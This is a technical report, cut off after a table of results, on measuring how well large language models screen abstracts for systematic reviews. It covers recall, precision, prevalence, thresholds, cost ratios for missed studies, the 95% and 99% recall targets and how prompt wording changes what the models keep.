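# Sensitivity and precision when large language models screen abstracts, and why thresholds are set to protect recall

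## What abstract screening is and how its errors are counted

A systematic review answers one question by finding and combining all the relevant research. Reviewers write down in advance what they will look for, search the literature, discard studies that do not qualify and work out what the rest show together. Most clinical guidelines draw on systematic reviews, and software engineers and other researchers outside medicine also use the method. Much of the work is reading, because a search can return tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, of which only a handful belong in the review. For several years, researchers have been testing whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make the first pass through them.

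In *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) describe how reviewers write a protocol, search databases, screen every record against fixed inclusion criteria, extract data from the studies that qualify, judge the quality of those studies and then combine their results statistically. A record here is one title and abstract from the search. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that an average review takes 67 weeks and about five people.

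Reviewers select studies in two passes. They first read titles and abstracts, then fetch the full text of the remaining records and decide again. *Selecting studies to include in the review*, from Cochrane, the international network whose reviews set the standard in medicine, requires at least two people to make the final inclusion decisions independently, from full texts where possible. At the abstract stage, a second person is only desirable. In Cochrane's training slides, *Selecting studies* (2022), the reader of an abstract asks "could the record meet all eligibility criteria?" and the reader of a full text asks whether it does. The slides advise removing obviously irrelevant records at the first pass while staying inclusive. Abstract screening deliberately favors inclusion because the full-text pass can catch a record kept by mistake, but normally not one excluded by mistake.

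### What the model receives and returns

An LLM screener takes over some or all of the first pass. It receives the review's eligibility criteria, the title and abstract of a record, and instructions for answering. Sciurti and colleagues, for example, built each prompt from a description of the review's topic, the screening criteria with a request for a rating, and the record itself. The model does not receive the full paper. Between 7% and 14% of the records in their three reviews also had no abstract, so the model had to rate those by title alone.

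The models' outputs vary more across studies than their inputs. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, asked for only an include-or-exclude decision in a machine-readable format. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, asked for one of three letters, standing for include, exclude, or full-text assessment when unsure, and a reason of at most one sentence. Sciurti and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the record belonged in the review. The browser tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) stores an inclusion probability with reasons and supporting passages, which a human reviewer can check against the abstract.

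When a model scores each record, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a record goes on to the next stage. Sciurti and colleagues tried 25, 50 and 75. A model that answers only "include" or "exclude" has no visible threshold, but the wording of its prompt can have a similar effect. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) wrote a series of prompts that favoured inclusion more and more strongly, and each produced different behaviour.

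### Four possible outcomes

To score a screener, an evaluator compares its decisions with a reference standard, a set of decisions the evaluator treats as correct. Each record is relevant or irrelevant under the standard, and the screener either keeps or excludes it, so there are four possible combinations. A confusion matrix is a table of the number of records in each combination.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant. An LLM screener that keeps 95% of the relevant records and excludes 90% of the irrelevant ones would produce these counts:

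| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 95 true positives | 990 false positives | 1,085 |
| Excluded | 5 false negatives | 8,910 true negatives | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Somebody will have to read the 990 false positives at the next stage to discover that they do not belong. The 5 false negatives are more serious. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) point out in *LLM4SCREENLIT* that wrongly rejecting a relevant study loses evidence, possibly for good, whereas wrongly keeping an irrelevant one wastes effort. They add that the wasted effort still matters, because a screener that passed nearly everything would hardly be worth running.

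These counts depend on which decisions serve as the standard. In a review of vaccine literacy that Sciurti and colleagues reused, the human reviewers passed 64 of 1,757 records at the abstract stage and 18 after reading the full texts, so they rejected 46 at the second stage. If a model excludes one of those 46, the exclusion is a false negative by the abstract-stage standard but correct by the full-text standard.

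Error counts also depend on whether the unit is the record or the trial. One trial can produce a protocol, a main report, conference abstracts and follow-up papers, and each is a separate record. Fagerberg and colleagues worked with a Cochrane review in which 53 trials accounted for 93 relevant references. Missing one of those references doesn't necessarily mean missing a trial, though it may mean missing some of what was published about one.

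Studies differ in how they count records for which the model gives no usable answer. Sciurti and colleagues scored an invalid response as 0, which excluded the record. Sanghera and colleagues labelled the record "include" when repeated queries failed. Madeyski and colleagues recommend labelling such records "include" because a human would have to look at them anyway in a real review. Invalid answers were rare in the study by Sciurti and colleagues (0.3% at most), but a typical search finds so few relevant records that even a few invalid answers counted in the wrong cell could change the result.

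### The basic measures

All the usual measures are ratios of the cells in the table above: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | What it is | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of relevant records that the screener keeps | TP / (TP + FN) | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| Lost evidence | Share of relevant records that the screener wrongly excludes (1 − recall) | FN / (TP + FN) | 5 / 100 = 5% |
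| Specificity | Share of irrelevant records that the screener excludes | TN / (TN + FP) | 8,910 / 9,900 = 90% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of kept records that are relevant | TP / (TP + FP) | 95 / 1,085 = 8.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of excluded records that are irrelevant | TN / (TN + FN) | 8,910 / 8,915 = 99.9% |
| Prevalence | Share of all screened records that are relevant | (TP + FN) / all records | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |

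"Sensitivity" and "recall" are the same quantity. Medical papers tend to use the first term and computer scientists the second; this report uses "recall" from here on. A screener's operating point is its recall and specificity at one threshold or with one prompt. Summary scores such as the Matthews correlation coefficient combine the four cells of the confusion matrix into one number.

Most of the confusion about these measures comes from their different denominators. Recall is calculated over the relevant records and specificity over the irrelevant ones, so neither changes if the search brings in more of the other kind. Precision is calculated over the records the screener kept, and negative predictive value over those it excluded. Both groups contain relevant and irrelevant records, so these two measures depend on how many of each the search found.

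Negative predictive value is the easiest of the four measures to misread. Sciurti and colleagues found values consistently around 99%. But a program that excluded all 10,000 records in the worked example without reading any would also have a negative predictive value of 99%, because 9,900 of its exclusions would be correct, even though it would miss all 100 relevant records. In the three reviews that Sciurti and colleagues used, the same program would have scored between 96% and 99%. When relevant records are this rare, almost any set of exclusions consists almost entirely of irrelevant records, so a high negative predictive value indicates little about how many relevant records the screener missed.

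### Why precision depends on prevalence

Precision is misleading in the opposite direction: it can make a decent screener look hopeless. The reason is easiest to see by following the two streams of records that end up in the kept pile. As shares of all records, the relevant ones that get through amount to recall × prevalence. The irrelevant ones that get through amount to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first stream divided by both together:

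precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula from Bayes' theorem. In the example, relevant records that pass screening make up 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 of all records, and irrelevant records that pass make up 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. The screener passes only a tenth of the irrelevant records, but there are 99 times as many of them as relevant ones, so most of the records that pass are irrelevant. Precision is 0.0095 / 0.1085, or just under 9%.

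If the same screener, with the same recall and specificity, screens 1,000 records, 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant, it keeps 475 relevant records and 50 irrelevant ones. Its precision is then 475 / 525, or about 90%.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes the relationship using the ratio of relevant to irrelevant records instead of prevalence. Rearranging that version shows that the odds that a kept record is relevant equal the odds before screening multiplied by recall / (1 − specificity). For this screener, the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, which raises even odds to 9.5 to 1 but raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 10.

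A prevalence of 1% is, if anything, high for a medical review. Sanghera and colleagues re-ran the searches of 23 Cochrane reviews and found nearly 120,000 records, of which 271, a little over 0.2%, were on the reviews' inclusion lists. One of those searches, for a review about getting stroke services to follow evidence-based recommendations, returned 20,319 records for 7 inclusions. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* ranged from 20 eligible studies among 3,966 to 70 among 485. Some test sets have a much higher prevalence, sometimes by design. Hida and colleagues picked five software-engineering reviews to cover prevalences from 2.9% to 53.0%.

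The table below applies the worked example's recall of 0.95 and specificity of 0.90 to several sets of records. The precision figures are calculations from the formula, not results from running a model on those reviews.

| Set of records | Relevant / all | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute stroke care | 7 / 20,319 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| A review of treatments | 20 / 3,966 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
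| Worked example | 100 / 10,000 | 1% | 8.8% |
| Vaccine literacy, abstract stage | 64 / 1,757 | 3.6% | 26% |
| Stem cells after a heart attack | 93 / 790 | 11.8% | 56% |
| Even mix | 500 / 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

Published results show the same pattern. The model in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) had a recall of 91.18%, a specificity of 86.38% and a precision of 2.69%. Precision was this low largely because relevant records were rare. Solving the formula for prevalence shows that only about 4 in every 1,000 records were relevant. If half the records had been relevant, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of about 87%. Sanghera and colleagues also saw precision fall when they moved from a small, enriched test set to their full Cochrane searches.

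Low precision, then, may reflect rare relevant records more than a poor model, so it is fairer to compare precision with prevalence. In the worked example, a person would have to read 100 unscreened records to find one relevant record, but only about 11 of the records the screener kept. Much higher precision would be hard to achieve. To reach 50% at the same recall, the screener could let through only 95 of the 9,900 irrelevant records, a specificity of 99%.

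The formula assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when the proportion of relevant records changes, which is reasonable only if the records of each kind are similar in both sets. Irrelevant records differ a lot in difficulty. Fagerberg and colleagues' set had 651 "easy" exclusions from a repeated search and 41 references that the original reviewers had rejected only after opening the full text. A set with a larger share of these harder exclusions would probably lower a model's specificity, whatever the prevalence. Reviews also differ in ways that prevalence does not capture. Among the five reviews that Hida and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini's agreement with the human labels was lowest for the one with almost equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant records.

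### What moving the threshold does

The search determines prevalence, but reviewers can choose the threshold. Lowering it keeps every record that already passed and adds those with scores between the new threshold and the old one. Because this removes no true or false positives and may add some of each, recall cannot fall and specificity cannot rise.

Lowering the threshold may not raise recall. Sciurti and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a review of antibiotic-resistant infections. Its recall was 99.7% and its specificity about 12.7% at all three thresholds, from 75 down to 25.

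Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, but not always. Suppose a lower threshold in the worked example admits 600 more records, 2 of them relevant. Recall rises from 95% to 97%, but the number of records kept grows to 1,685 and precision drops from 8.8% to 5.8%. Precision rises only if the share of relevant records is higher among the new records than among those already kept, which here means more than about 1 in 11. The share is normally lower among the new records, because a model that ranks records sensibly has already placed most of the relevant ones near the top. Brabec and colleagues note that precision can nevertheless move either way as the threshold changes. When there are few relevant records, a cluster of them just below the old threshold is enough to raise precision.

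The guarantee about recall holds only for a fixed set of scores. A new prompt produces new scores, so recall can rise or fall. Across the models and prompts that Sanghera and colleagues compared, higher recall tended to come with lower precision, but the correlation was only −0.47. When Hida and colleagues sent records to Llama 3.3 70B in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, 5.6% to 26.7% of its decisions changed, depending on the review, and on some reviews it missed more relevant records. A team that changes the prompt or the batch size therefore has to measure recall again.

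## Deciding how much recall a review needs

Before choosing a threshold, a review team has to decide how many relevant records it is willing to miss. Most teams want to miss as few as possible, because reviewers can remove wrongly included records at the full-text stage but seldom recover wrongly excluded ones. Missing studies can also bias the review's conclusions, which doctors may act on. On this view, low precision is acceptable if it keeps recall high.

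The argument for protecting recall is older than LLM screening. Wallace, Trikalinos and colleagues (2010), in *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews*, wrote that wrongly excluding an eligible paper is a much more serious error than wrongly including an ineligible one. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, add that a review has to look correct as well as be correct, because regulators use reviews when they license drugs and someone may challenge the result in court.

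### What a wrong inclusion costs

Shemilt, Khan and colleagues (2016), in *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods*, recorded how long each task took in a review of medical teaching in UK general practice. Reading an abstract took one minute. Retrieving a full text took four minutes, and each of two reviewers then needed five minutes to read it. Each abstract included unnecessarily therefore took 14 minutes of staff time, which cost just under £16 at that project's rates.

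Checking one false positive takes little time, but a review can have many of them. At 14 minutes each, the 990 false positives in the previous section's worked example would take about 230 hours. Two people each reading all 10,000 abstracts, at a minute per abstract, would need about 330 hours in total.

A model that passes most of the irrelevant records, as the small Llama model did in the review of antibiotic-resistant infections, saves too little reading to be worth using. The number of records left to read is a better guide to this than precision. When Sciurti and colleagues scored their models against the final full-text decisions, the settings that missed nothing had a precision of 9.1% at best, but the share of records they correctly excluded ranged from about 12% to 89%.

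### Whether a wrong exclusion is final

Besides searching databases, reviewers find studies by checking the reference lists of the studies they include, looking through trial registers and writing to researchers in the field. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, point out that studies of screening errors usually ignore these other routes and so may overstate how much the errors harm a review.

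There is little evidence on how many missed studies the other routes recover. In the medical-teaching review, Shemilt and colleagues found that one of the studies quicker screening methods would have missed had a distinctive perspective. They believe that consulting stakeholders would have recovered it, but that checking reference lists would not. A team would therefore be unwise to lower its recall target on the assumption that reference lists will recover the studies it misses.

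Some wrong exclusions do no harm because the full-text stage would have removed the record anyway. Madeyski and colleagues describe a test on two software-engineering reviews in which ChatGPT-4 wrongly excluded 16 and 35 records. After full-text screening, only 2 and 4 of these, respectively, still counted as lost evidence. A trial with several reports can also stay in the review when some of them are wrongly excluded. Thomas and colleagues counted a trial as lost only if their classifier rejected every report of it, reasoning that one surviving report would alert the review team to the rest.

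### Whether missing studies change the conclusion

A meta-analysis, the statistical part of many reviews, averages the results of the included studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If the other studies keep their relative weights, leaving one out shifts the average by that study's weight multiplied by the gap between its result and the average of the rest. Missing any one study lowers recall by the same amount, but if the gap is 0.2, missing a study with 30% of the weight shifts the average by 0.06, while missing one with 2% shifts it by 0.004.

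Few researchers have checked what happens in real reviews. Waffenschmidt and colleagues found two evaluations that had re-run meta-analyses without the studies that a single human screener missed. Between them they covered seven screenings:

| Review | Screener | Studies missed | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm 2011 | Experienced | 2 of 19 (11%) | Negligible |
| Greig 2012 | Experienced | 2 of 36 (6%) | Negligible |
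| Bucher 2015 | Experienced | 0 of 18 | None |
| Park 2015 | Experienced | 1 of 169 (1%) | Negligible |
| Wilhelm 2011 | Less experienced | 11 of 19 (58%) | Substantial |
| Greig 2012 | Less experienced | 7 of 36 (19%) | Substantial |
| Bucher 2015 | Less experienced | 3 of 18 (17%) | Substantial |

Seven screenings are far too few to establish a safe limit somewhere between 11% and 17%, especially since one person was responsible for all three substantial changes. The table does show that screeners can miss enough studies to change a review's findings, and that a review can lose a few studies with little effect on its findings.

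Other evidence suggests that small losses are mostly harmless. Shemilt and colleagues simulated a cheaper workflow that reached 95% recall and lost 8 of the 169 eligible studies in the medical-teaching review, none of which had contributed to either of the review's in-depth syntheses. *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2022) examined the 25 records, out of 2,310, that the classifier wrongly discarded. Twelve had no abstract, and four of those were corrections or replies to studies already in the register. Only two of the 25 concerned studies of an intervention, and neither reported the results of a randomized trial.

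*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* argues that only 100% recall guarantees an unchanged review, since one missing study could change a conclusion. But it adds that a review estimating a treatment effect or a test's accuracy may need only a large enough, unbiased sample of the literature.

Screening errors may not be random. The trials that Thomas and colleagues' classifier lost were overwhelmingly older, and three of the 25 missed COVID-19 records were about virus mutations, a subject probably absent from that classifier's training data. If studies that are hard to recognise also tend to have different results, even a small loss will bias the average. Recall measures only the share of relevant studies a model finds, so it makes sense to look at what kinds of study it misses too.

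### Putting a price on a missed study

A missed study is worse than a needless inclusion, and a team can express how much worse as a ratio, k, which is the number of needless inclusions it considers as bad as one missed relevant record. This ratio gives a rule for deciding whether to include each record.

Let p be the probability that a record is relevant, and let one needless inclusion cost 1 unit. Excluding the record costs k units if it is relevant, so the expected cost is pk. Keeping it costs 1 unit if it is irrelevant, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Keeping the record is at least as good as excluding it when

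1 − p ≤ pk, or p ≥ 1 / (1 + k)

If a team judges missing a relevant record to be 10 times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one (k = 10), it should keep any record with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being relevant, or about 9%. With k = 30, the cut-off is 1 in 31, or about 3%.

Madeyski and colleagues suggest weighting a missed study 10 times as heavily as a needless inclusion by default, and cite a 2024 study by Khraisha and colleagues that used a weight of 30. They support this default by comparing models with a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient. Where a heavier penalty for missed studies changed which model came out best, the change happened at a weight below 7, so the choice of best model is unlikely to depend on setting the weight at exactly 10. The comparison does not show that a missed study is as bad as ten needless inclusions, and Madeyski and colleagues advise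 asking the people who will use the review how to weigh the two errors.

The choice matters a great deal when relevant records are rare. Suppose the model's scores sort the 10,000 records of the worked example into five bands:

| Band (highest scores first) | Records | Relevant | Share relevant | Recall if kept down to this band | Smallest k that justifies keeping the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
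| 1 | 200 | 70 | 35% | 70% | 2 |
| 2 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 88% | 16 |
| 3 | 585 | 7 | 1.2% | 95% | 83 |
| 4 | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 97% | 299 |
| 5 | 8,315 | 3 | 0.04% | 100% | 2,771 |

Treating a missed study as 10 times as bad as a needless inclusion would not protect recall here, although it sounds cautious. The team would keep only the top band and lose 30 of the 100 relevant records. If it treated a missed study as 30 times as bad, it would lose 12. A team with a 95% recall target would keep the top three bands, which makes sense under this weighting only if a missed study is as bad as 83 needless inclusions.

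The two approaches can give the same threshold when relevant records are common. Shemilt and colleagues set the threshold of their COVID-19 classifier using 16,123 records, 37% of them relevant. By their counts, 17% of the records scoring 20 to 29 out of 100 were relevant, compared with 7% of those scoring 10 to 19. A cost ratio of 10 would therefore put the threshold at around 20, for a recall of 96%. Of the records scoring 7 to 9, 3.6% were relevant, compared with 1.2% of those scoring below 7. A cost ratio of 30 would put the threshold at about 7, the score they chose to reach 99% recall.

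Recall varies from one review to the next under the cost rule, whereas a recall target fixes the recall and lets the work needed to reach it vary. A target is easier to explain and check, but a team may have to read hundreds of full texts to find one more study, or may stop at 95% recall when the next few records are quite likely to be relevant. The cost rule avoids both problems, but it needs real probabilities, and a model's rating of 9 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 9% chance of relevance. It also treats every missed study as equally bad.

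Conventional practice suggests a much higher cost ratio than 10 or 30. In the medical-teaching review, the all-human methods cost £1,975 to £4,660 more than the cheaper workflow, which reached 95% recall, for each extra eligible study they found. Dividing by the £16 cost of a needless inclusion gives a ratio of roughly 125 to 300. A team that insists on double screening is acting as though missing a study were that many times worse than including one needlessly. That ratio may be too high, since the eight extra studies found in this review made no difference to the in-depth syntheses.

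### Where the 95% and 99% targets came from

The 95% convention goes back at least to *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006), which tested a classifier on 15 drug reviews. It measured the work saved at 95% recall, beyond what discarding records at random would save. The classifier saved some work on 11 of the 15 topics, and at least half the work on three. Wallace and colleagues note that this classifier was meant to help update existing reviews. For screening new reviews, they had the stricter aim of losing no eligible citations, and in three test reviews their system cut the reading by 40% to nearly 50% without losing any.

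Fixing recall at 95% makes classifiers easy to compare, but it does not show that a review can safely lose 5% of its studies. Researchers testing LLMs have still adopted that figure. Madeyski and colleagues cite a 2024 study that required at least 95% recall and a 2025 study that suggested 95% recall with about 50% precision.

*An evaluation of DistillerSR’s machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening* provides the best case for a 95% recall target. It simulated screening with software that puts the records most likely to be relevant first. The researchers ran the simulation ten times on each of ten reviews. By the time the software had found 95% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage, it had found every study in the final reviews. Continuing to 100% added no included studies, and the median difference in the number of records to screen was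 40.6%. In seven of the ten reviews, reaching 100% meant screening more than 90% of all the records. This result applies to a target measured against abstract-stage decisions. If a team measures 95% against the final list of included studies, the missing 5% are by definition studies that belonged in the review.

The 99% target can be traced to Cochrane's Information Retrieval Methods Group. Thomas and colleagues built a classifier to pick out reports of randomized trials from the searches that feed Cochrane's trial database. The group told them that the classifier would have to find at least 99% of such reports, and that this mattered more than saving work. They chose the threshold on 49,025 records with known labels. Precision on those records was about 8%, so only about one in 12 of the records kept described a trial, but the classifier still discarded 58% of all records.

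Thomas and colleagues then ran their classifier on trials already included in Cochrane reviews. It found 43,783 of 44,007 (99.5%), and the 224 it missed came from 178 of 4,296 reviews. The team did not test whether missing those trials would have changed any results. The 99.5% excludes records with very short titles or abstracts, which people screen instead. With those records included, recall fell to 93.8%, which the team calls unacceptably low.

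They defend 99% partly on the grounds that Cochrane's standard search filter for trials finds only 98.5% of them, so the classifier loses no more than a method reviewers already trust. It also makes sense to hold a shared tool to a stricter standard than a screener for one review, because if the classifier rejects a trial, every later review that relies on the database may miss it. The requirement has remained in use. Shemilt and colleagues applied it to the COVID-19 register, where it limited the workload reduction to 24%, and *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews*, from 2025, describes a newer model with the same 99% recall.

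Screening cannot recover studies that the search missed. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together returned 96% of the included references overall, but there was a 33% chance that any one review would miss more than 5%. If a search finds 96% of the relevant studies and screening keeps 95% of those, the review ends up with about 91%. The same paper calls acceptable recall "open for debate", since some reviewers would accept losing 5% and others would pursue 100% regardless of the effort. *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews* quotes one group of developers who feared that their approach "may be doomed" if users insisted on 100% recall.

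### How many studies people miss

Human screeners do not reach 100% recall either. Waffenschmidt and colleagues found that a single screener missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies across 23 screenings by nine people. The median was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones, and the worst screening missed 58%. The researchers suspect that vague eligibility criteria explain some of the missed studies, because the review with the narrowest question produced the best results in one of the evaluations.

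Results elsewhere vary at least as much. The title of *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* gives the main finding of a randomized trial in which 280 people on Cochrane's volunteer platform made 24,942 decisions. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collects three earlier studies, two of them with many student reviewers, in which individual reviewers' recall ranged from 47% to 90%. Pairs of reviewers missed only an estimated 0% to 1% of eligible studies.

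In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) examined 25 reviews from one US center and found that 10.76% of individual decisions at the abstract stage disagreed with the final list of included studies. This figure combines wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions, so it is not the share of relevant studies missed.

If we take the averages at face value, about three-quarters or more of the errors that Wang and colleagues counted were needless inclusions. At that center a record went forward if either reviewer passed it, so at most one of the two decisions on any finally included study was a wrong exclusion. Included studies made up 5.48% of the citations, so wrong exclusions made up at most 2.74% of all decisions. Wang and colleagues could not count studies that both reviewers wrongly excluded, because those studies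 dropped out of the process.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that replaces one of two reviewers, working alongside a human, is probably good enough if its error rates are similar to people's. They reason that software should not be held to a standard that human reviewers don't meet. A model that excludes records by itself replaces both reviewers, so it ought to perform as well as the pair. If it only matched one person, the review would have the recall of single screening, and *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* judges the evidence too weak to make single screening the standard.

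According to Swab, as of July 2025 Cochrane reviews were not supposed to use active-learning tools, which learn from reviewers' decisions as they go, to eliminate records automatically. Older software gave some grounds for caution. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* reports a fully automated simulation in which the machine-learning tool Abstrackr missed a median of 11% of the studies in the systematic reviews. In all but two of those reviews, it missed more than a single human reviewer did.

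People who work on reviews expect less recall than the 99% rule requires. Between 3 June and 2 July 2025, Flemyng surveyed 92 people with an interest or experience in the field (*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, 2025). Her slides give four figures for the recall respondents expected of screening with AI, from 85% to 92.5%. Respondents expected more of systematic reviews than of other kinds, and supported using AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings.

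These are weak grounds for setting a target, because the sample was small and open to anyone interested, and Flemyng reports that some respondents were unsure what recall and precision meant in context. The answers about searching support this. Respondents expected a search to have a precision of 70% to 80%, but relevant records often make up 1% or less of what a medical search returns.

### Why rapid and scoping reviews may accept less

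A rapid review answers a question for someone who has to decide soon, so the team leaves out some of the usual steps. *Paper 2: Performing rapid reviews* reports that up to 40% of such reviews use a single researcher at each stage of selection, though it recommends a second check of the excluded records where there is time. Waffenschmidt and colleagues consider one experienced screener acceptable here because they regard the loss of recall as marginal. A late answer may be no use to the person who asked for it, so the time spent on each needless inclusion matters more than usual, which lowers the cost ratio.

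Scoping reviews map what researchers have studied and how. They often don't pool results, in which case a missed study can't distort an average. Madeyski and colleagues suggest that scoping reviews may tolerate missed studies better than formal systematic reviews. But if a scoping review is meant to list every study on a subject or to fill a database, each missed study is a failure in itself.

High recall may also be harder to achieve in a scoping review. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people and models on 1,131 records for a review of what gaze means in social interaction. Many of the papers mentioned eye tracking without studying the social meaning of gaze, and others studied that meaning without using the expected words. A team of four trained assistants, the review's lead,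 and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 42% to 45% of the records and found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies known to be eligible. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57% of the records.

Even these figures may be too high. Figalová and colleagues could confirm that a study was eligible only if someone had read its full text. Because 209 records never went forward to full-text review and 63 full texts could not be obtained, any eligible studies among them are missing from the calculation. Neither the human screeners nor any model tested would have met a 95% recall target.

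## Getting a usable relevance score from the model

A recall target is useful only if the team can adjust the screener to meet it. This is easiest when the model scores every record, because the team can then lower the threshold without running the model again. If the model only answers yes or no, the team has to change the prompt or the model.

### What a yes-or-no prompt decides

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose that for some record "include" gets a probability of 0.30 and "exclude" gets 0.70. On its most predictable setting, the model writes "exclude", as it would for any record where "include" is less likely. Repeated runs can still differ a little.

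A yes-or-no prompt therefore acts like a score with a threshold of one half. Under the cost rule in the previous section, that threshold corresponds to k = 1, where a missed study is as bad as a needless inclusion. The match is only approximate because token probabilities aren't reliable probabilities of relevance, but a plain yes-or-no question still does nothing to protect recall.

Many teams try to protect recall through the wording of the prompt. The browser tool *TiAb Review Plugin* tells the model "when in doubt, include". *TiAb Review Plugin* reports that, with this instruction and a threshold of 0.5, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview kept 255 of the 259 relevant records in five reviews related to sepsis, with a precision of 2% to 15%. The developers didn't run the model without the instruction, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed to recall.

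Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, compared two prompts, the second of which told the model to lean towards inclusion when unsure. They tested OLIVER, an open-source screening program, on a review of early symptoms before psychosis that had 7,741 abstracts and finally included 71 studies.

| Model | Included studies found, original prompt | Included studies found, inclusive prompt | False positives, original prompt | False positives, inclusive prompt |
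|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 31 (44%) | 60 (85%) | 159 | 1,896 |
| Gemini Flash | 15 (21%) | 39 (55%) | 49 | 529 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10 (14%) | 26 (37%) | 152 | 459 |

Grok found 29 more studies but also produced 1,737 more false positives, or about 60 for each additional study. The other two models produced about 20 for each additional study.

Encouraging the model to include records may not explain the whole gain, because the second prompt also reorganized the eligibility criteria. The original prompt listed studies of patients with psychosis and studies of the general population as separate criteria, and told the model to include a record only if it met all of them. Read literally, that rule would reject almost every record. The second prompt put both populations under one heading.

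### Prompts as hidden thresholds

In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tested wording on a much larger scale. They ran 515 prompts with three open models on four published medical reviews, screening titles and abstracts separately, for a total of 12,360 runs. Recall averaged 83.6% (standard deviation 17.0 percentage points), precision 18.5% (15.6) and specificity 36.6% (23.7).

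Those standard deviations also include differences between models and between reviews. Comparing the averages of individual prompts better isolates the effect of wording, since every prompt was tested on the same models and reviews. The prompts with the highest recall had a recall of 98.2% to 98.8% but a specificity of only 4.6% to 8.7%. The prompts with the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, had a recall of 72.2% to 78.7% and a specificity of 59.6% to 66.1%. Two teams could screen the same records with the same model, each using a sensible-looking prompt, and differ by more than 20 points in recall without either having chosen its recall level.

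The information about the review included in the prompt consistently affected performance. Adding the review's selection criteria lowered recall by 4.7 points on average and raised F1 by 8.1. Saying only that the papers were for a systematic review raised recall by 2.5 points. Adam and colleagues suggest that shorter, more general prompts may suit the first stage of screening, where recall matters most.

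That advice is risky. The prompt with the highest recall was "You are a world-class clinical researcher", followed only by instructions on the answer format. It kept 98.8% of the relevant records but also 91.3% of the irrelevant ones. A random 91.3% of all records would be expected to include 91.3% of the relevant ones, so the model added very little. Adam and colleagues estimate that the top-recall prompts would save a little over one week of a 67-week review, compared with more than eight weeks for the top-F1 prompts.

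A team that wants more recall would do better to keep the criteria in the prompt, ask for a score and lower the threshold than to remove the criteria. Lowering the threshold admits the next records in line without changing their order. Removing the criteria to admit more records also takes away the information the model needs to rank the relevant ones first.

The same prompt can also perform differently in a new model. *TiAb Review Plugin* tested an inclusion-leaning prompt on 1,993 records about animal models of depression. At a threshold of 0.5, the best recall fell from 96.1% with Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview to 88.9% with the later Gemini 3.8 Flash, while precision rose from 53.4% to 72.2%. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from none to medium also lowered recall, from 92.9% to 91.4%. Because the plugin stores a probability for each record rather than a yes-or-no answer, the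 lost recall could be recovered by lowering the threshold instead of rewriting the prompt. At a threshold of 0.05, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 97.5% recall with 38.9% precision.

### Short rating scales

The simplest graded score is a rating on a short scale. It works with any model that can follow instructions, including commercial models that return only text. Dennstädt, Zink and colleagues (2024), in *Title and abstract screening for literature reviews using large language models*, asked four open models to rate each record's relevance from 1 to 5. They tested the models on ten published datasets and kept every record rated 3 or more.

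| Model | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-NeuralChat | 98% | 19% |
| Platypus 2 | 97% | 38% |
| FlanT5 | 95% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 82% | 75% |

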